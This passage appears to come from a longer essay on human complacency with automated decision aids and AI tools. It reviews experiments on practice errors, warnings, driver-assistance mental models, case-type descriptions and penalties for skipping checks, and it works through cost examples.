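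Each group had only about ten people, so the percentages are rough, but the difference at the first missed fault is too large to attribute to chance. By the second, the students who had only heard the warning were doing about as well as the others, having learned from one real failure what the others learned in training. The training prevented about two errors for every three people, nearly all of them at the first missed fault, which matters a lot if the first error can kill someone. It may matter even more for AI users, because a user who never discovers the first error can't learn from it.

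Training with missed faults didn't help students catch wrong diagnoses. Both groups looked at about 60% of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis. At the end, 74% of the students accepted the wrong one, and they were split almost equally between the groups. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, students who experienced wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't watch the system more closely when no alarm was on.

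This may not contradict the finding by Biswas and colleagues that people carry their opinion of an AI from one task to the next, because catching a missed alarm and catching a wrong diagnosis take different habits. A person can distrust the whole aid and still know how to look for only one sort of failure. Similarly, a lawyer who practises on invented cases may learn to look up every case, but still not read the real ones to see whether they support the point.

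### How long the caution lasts

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) used a newer version of the simulation to test how long the effect of a failure lasts. The aid's first diagnosis was wrong for half of the 88 students. Everyone then saw either five or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one.

| | Accepted the final wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones | After 20 correct ones |
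|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Wrong first diagnosis | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, 20% of participants who had seen no failure accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 5% of those who had. The number of correct diagnoses in between made no reliable difference, but with so few errors the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

The early failure also lowered trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Over two hours, the students who had seen the early failure looked up 97% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others, and this difference didn't shrink as their trust came back. The extra checks had no detectable effect on how long verification took. The students' caution lasted longer than the caution people show after a loss in a gamble, which tends to fade within a few rounds. One reason may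 be that the failure came first, before the students had settled into a routine. Barron and colleagues likewise found that a warning had more effect before a run of good outcomes than after it. But two hours is short, and Manzey and colleagues point out that habits of this kind usually develop over months or years.

People can also look something up and miss what it shows. Of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, six had skipped some of the necessary readings. The other five had looked at everything, but four of them couldn't correctly report what they had seen. The running example assumes that a check catches every error. If it doesn't, a one-minute check has to catch at least two-thirds of errors to save time on average, so training people to check without taking in what they see could leave them worse off.

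*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review that Manzey co-wrote, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion: training and instructions cannot prevent people from following faulty decision aids. The later experiment doesn't really contradict this. The fall from 20% to 5% is large, but some people who had seen the aid fail still made an error by following it.

The students also could not stop using the aid. An employee can, and one who sees a chatbot fail in the first five minutes of training may decide never to open it again. Suppose that, without training, everyone in the running example would accept answers unchecked, and that answering a question without the system takes 10 minutes. Training that got them all to check answers would save half a minute per question. But if it made more than about one user in 18 abandon the system, it would waste more time than it saved.

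### Limits that drivers never meet

Driving researchers have studied how warnings affect people whose experience doesn't support them. Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set speed and distance from the vehicle ahead, but drivers can't guess its limits from using it on a clear road. *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes when interacting with in-vehicle automation*, a doctoral dissertation, includes a simulator study in which drivers read one of three descriptions of such a system. One was accurate, one left out the possible failures, and one added failures that never happened. The participants then drove the same route three times over six weeks.

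As the drivers gained experience, their understanding of the system converged, whichever description they had read. But limits they didn't encounter tended to disappear from their understanding. This helps if the limit doesn't exist but is dangerous if it does, and drivers can't tell which is the case from never having encountered it. *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, a study of 15 drivers by Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, found the same thing on real roads.

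People seem to learn a system's limits quickly when they experience them. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality* (2023) compared drivers who encountered only routine situations with drivers who also encountered rare ones that the system couldn't handle. The first group needed four sessions to understand the system as well as the second did after one. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015), a study of 26 people, drivers also understood cruise control better after it had failed, though their trust in it did not change.

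Written information can work too, at least while it's fresh. In *The Impact of Drivers’ Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies on Safety*, also from the AAA Foundation, 78 drivers received different information about adaptive cruise control. A modest amount of information about what the system does and where it fails produced large differences in understanding, and then in performance.

Recent work is less encouraging about behaviour. *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding of and Performance* (Zhang, Kim and Brennan, 2025) found that training improved drivers' knowledge of what assistance systems can and cannot do. Some kinds of training also led to faster responses or better steering, but the AAA Foundation's summary describes these gains as inconsistent and reports no evidence of better decisions. In an experiment described in Devdiscourse's *AI-powered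 driving systems may trigger complacency*, drivers had to take over when the traffic braked suddenly. Those who had learned what the system could do reacted faster than the other groups, but those who had learned about its limits did not. Drivers given a list of limits may learn that something could go wrong but not what to do about it.

### How often should practice errors occur?

A training session that shows errors at their true rate will often show none. If a system is wrong 5% of the time, a user has to see 59 answers to have a 95% chance of meeting at least one error, and if it is wrong 1% of the time, 299. Trainers therefore have a good reason to add errors. Bahner and colleagues did this by having their aid miss a fifth of the faults in training. But a user who sees four errors in 20 practice answers also learns to expect errors 20% of the time, even if the true rate is 5%.

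The harm this does depends on how long errors take to repair. In the running example, checking is the better policy at any error rate above 1 in 30, so a user who thinks the rate is 20% still does the right thing. If a repair takes 10 minutes instead of 30, accepting answers unchecked is better, and a user who believes the false rate wastes time checking. Suppose the user starts with no opinion, learns from the 20 practice answers and then updates by Bayes' rule, giving practice and real answers equal weight. They would need about 56 real answers before their estimate of the error rate fell below 10%, where accepting becomes the better policy. By then they would have lost about half an hour to unnecessary checks.

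That is a small drawback, because experience corrects the false rate. But experience would also wear away the protection. If users update at the slow rate that Strickland and colleagues fitted to the ship experiments, an estimate that starts at 80% reliability will, on average, be within a percentage point of the true 95% after about 90 answers. From then on, ordinary swings in the estimate can lead the user to stop checking, as they could for someone who had no training. Practice errors may therefore need repeating.

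Trainers could also tell people that errors are more common in the practice set than in real use, for example, "Four of these 20 answers are wrong, but in normal use it's about one in 20." People would then learn what an error looks like from the practice and how often to expect one from the statement. It is an open question whether people can separate the two, since seeing four errors might easily affect their expectations more than the stated rate does.

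Simulated experience avoids the false rate by letting people sample outcomes from a known distribution, as fast as they like. Robin Hogarth and Emre Soyer reported in 2011 that people answered questions about probability more accurately after sampling simulated outcomes than after working from a written description. In a 2013 study by Christine Kaufmann, Martin Weber and Emily Haisley, people who sampled the possible returns of a risky fund put more money into it than people who read the figures, and gave lower estimates of the chance of a loss. Neither experiment involved AI, but the second gives reason to doubt that simulation will make users more careful. The 50 simulated trials in Yuviler-Gavish and Gopher's study also made people rely more on a decision aid.

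A simulator for the running example would probably work better if it showed totals rather than single answers. After 100 simulated answers, about a quarter of users would still have results that made accepting answers unchecked look better than checking them. After 1,000, fewer than 1% would. A program can simulate 1,000 answers instantly and show the totals, which are about 1,000 minutes of checking if the user checks every answer and 1,500 minutes of repairs if they check none. But those totals are a description, and people may treat them like one. The simulation also needs an accurate error rate, and companies rarely know how often a system fails at a particular user's work.

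### Warnings about particular kinds of case

Practice teaches people what a failure looks like, and a well-chosen description might do the same with less effort. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested descriptions such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance." They recruited 225 people online for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite photographs and identifying birds. In each task, some people worked alone, some saw an AI's answer, and some saw the AI's answer and also a description whenever the case was of a type the AI was bad at.

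Everyone with an AI was told it was 90% accurate. Of the 30 cases each person judged, 20 were ordinary, and the AI got 19 of those right. The other ten came from two difficult groups of five, such as very short reviews or two similar species of woodpecker. The AI got two cases right in one group and one in the other.

| Task | AI with descriptions, compared with no AI | Where the descriptions seemed to help |
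|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | About 14 points more accurate | Ordinary cases |
| Satellite photographs | No detectable difference | No overall gain |
| Birds | About 8 points more accurate | Ordinary cases and the woodpeckers |

These gains are relative to people working alone. The overall improvement over seeing the AI's answers without descriptions was not statistically reliable in any task, possibly because each group had only 25 people. The satellite task left little room for improvement, since people got about 90% right without help.

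The description helped most clearly with the woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answer did worse on them than people working alone, because they followed it into avoidable errors. Adding the description removed this disadvantage. With the hotel reviews, people knew which cases the AI was bad at and still did no better on them. Cabrera and colleagues think they didn't know how to correct the answer. But there were only two possible answers, so people could have been right 80% of the time by reversing the AI's answer in the group where it was 20% accurate. In *Learning to Trust*, many people similarly failed to learn that an AI's high confidence meant it was probably wrong. People seem to find it easier to stop following a bad signal than to use it in reverse.

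The descriptions also seem to have made people follow the AI more on ordinary cases. When users are warned about some of an AI's weaknesses, they may take the absence of a warning as a good sign. Following the AI more helped here because it was 95% accurate on the cases without warnings. It would do harm if a company had found only half of a system's weaknesses, since users would then trust the system more on the half the company had missed. The descriptions did not detectably change how much people said they trusted the AI or how helpful they found it.

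In an exploratory analysis, Cabrera and colleagues found that people with descriptions became more accurate by about 0.6 points with each review and 0.3 points with each bird. On the reviews, they started out no more accurate than people who saw only the AI's answers. So even a description that appears at the right moment may take some practice to use.

Descriptions have an advantage over practice, though, because a company can revise them on the day it updates a model. Cabrera and colleagues suggest this because an update can make users' existing knowledge wrong. They also recommend keeping descriptions few and short, since people start to ignore alerts that appear all the time. A chatbot's permanent disclaimer goes against this advice.

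### Putting a cost on skipping the check

If people choose whatever has worked best on most occasions, designers could change which option that is. A seat-belt chime does this. Driving without a belt almost never ends in a crash, but the chime makes it unpleasant every time. Yakobi, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Reliance on small samples and the value of taxing reckless behaviors*, call such a penalty a tax and show that it can backfire.

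In the first experiment, 85 people chose repeatedly among three buttons and saw how many points each would have given. The safe button averaged 1.35 points. A moderately risky one usually gave 2 points, minus any tax, but had a 3% chance of an "accident" that took away 20. A very risky one usually gave 1.5 points, had a 6% chance of the same accident, and was never taxed.

| Tax | Chose safe | Chose moderately risky | Chose very risky | Accidents per 100 choices |
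|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 50% | 7% | 1.9 |
| 0.4 points | 58% | 36% | 6% | 1.4 |
| 0.8 points | 63% | 14% | 23% | 1.8 |

The moderate tax reduced accidents by about a quarter. Doubling it undid most of the benefit, because the moderately risky button then usually paid 1.2 points, less than the very risky one. Someone who remembered only a few past rounds would see that the very risky button had paid more in nearly all of them, even though it was by far the worst of the three on average.

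A second experiment, with 161 people and a safe button that paid a fixed amount, compared the two taxes again. Over the last 75 rounds, the higher tax led to more accidents than the lower one, with 3.6 versus 2.5 per 100 choices when the safe button paid 0.6 points, and 2.3 versus 1.9 when it paid 1.35. Yakobi and colleagues had predicted that the higher tax would help in the second case. This experiment had no untaxed condition, so the evidence that a moderate tax helps comes only from the first experiment.

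For an AI system, the tax could be a delay or a form to fill in before using an unchecked answer. The very risky button could be a different AI that the employer doesn't control. Suppose the employer in the running example adds a 45-second delay to unchecked answers, but workers can instead paste their questions into a free chatbot. That takes 30 seconds, and the chatbot is wrong 10% of the time.

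| | Time on most occasions | Average time, including repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Check the approved system | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Accept its answer, no delay | 0 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| Accept its answer, 45-second delay | 0.75 minutes | 2.25 minutes |
| Accept the free chatbot's answer | 0.5 minutes | 3.5 minutes |

A worker who remembers only a few error-free uses will accept the approved system's answers if there is no delay, but will switch to the chatbot, the worst choice on the list, if there is one. A delay under half a minute wouldn't make anyone switch to the chatbot, but it wouldn't make checking the quickest option either. Even if there were no chatbot, the delay would have to exceed a minute before checking was usually quicker. Employers might do better to shorten the check, for instance by showing the source of each claim beside it. Accepting would still be faster 19 times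 in 20, but a worker who saves only ten seconds by skipping a check has less reason to skip it. All of this is extrapolated from experiments with buttons and points. Real users also know why a delay is there, which might make them more careful or just annoyed.

### Practice errors with a language model

Jones and colleagues' experiments come close to testing practice errors with a language model. Every student had read that the adviser might be wrong, but only those who got feedback followed a bad model less than a good one. So the warning alone did little to protect students from a bad model, and seeing the errors did more. But the bad models were wrong half the time or always, which is very different from a good system with a few practice errors. Vicente and Matute found that a short warning could reduce errors without any practice, in a task where people could see the right answer if they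 looked.

Adding two groups to the paid task proposed earlier, which has 200 questions and checks that cost money, could separate the benefit of practice from the effect of the false error rate it teaches. Both groups would read the true error rate and the costs, then practise on 20 questions with immediate feedback. One group would see one error during practice and the other would see four. If the extra errors only make people take the stated rate seriously, the second group should check more when an error costs 30 cents and still accept answers when an error costs 15 cents. If the second group checks nearly everything in both versions, the practice has replaced the stated rate with a false one.
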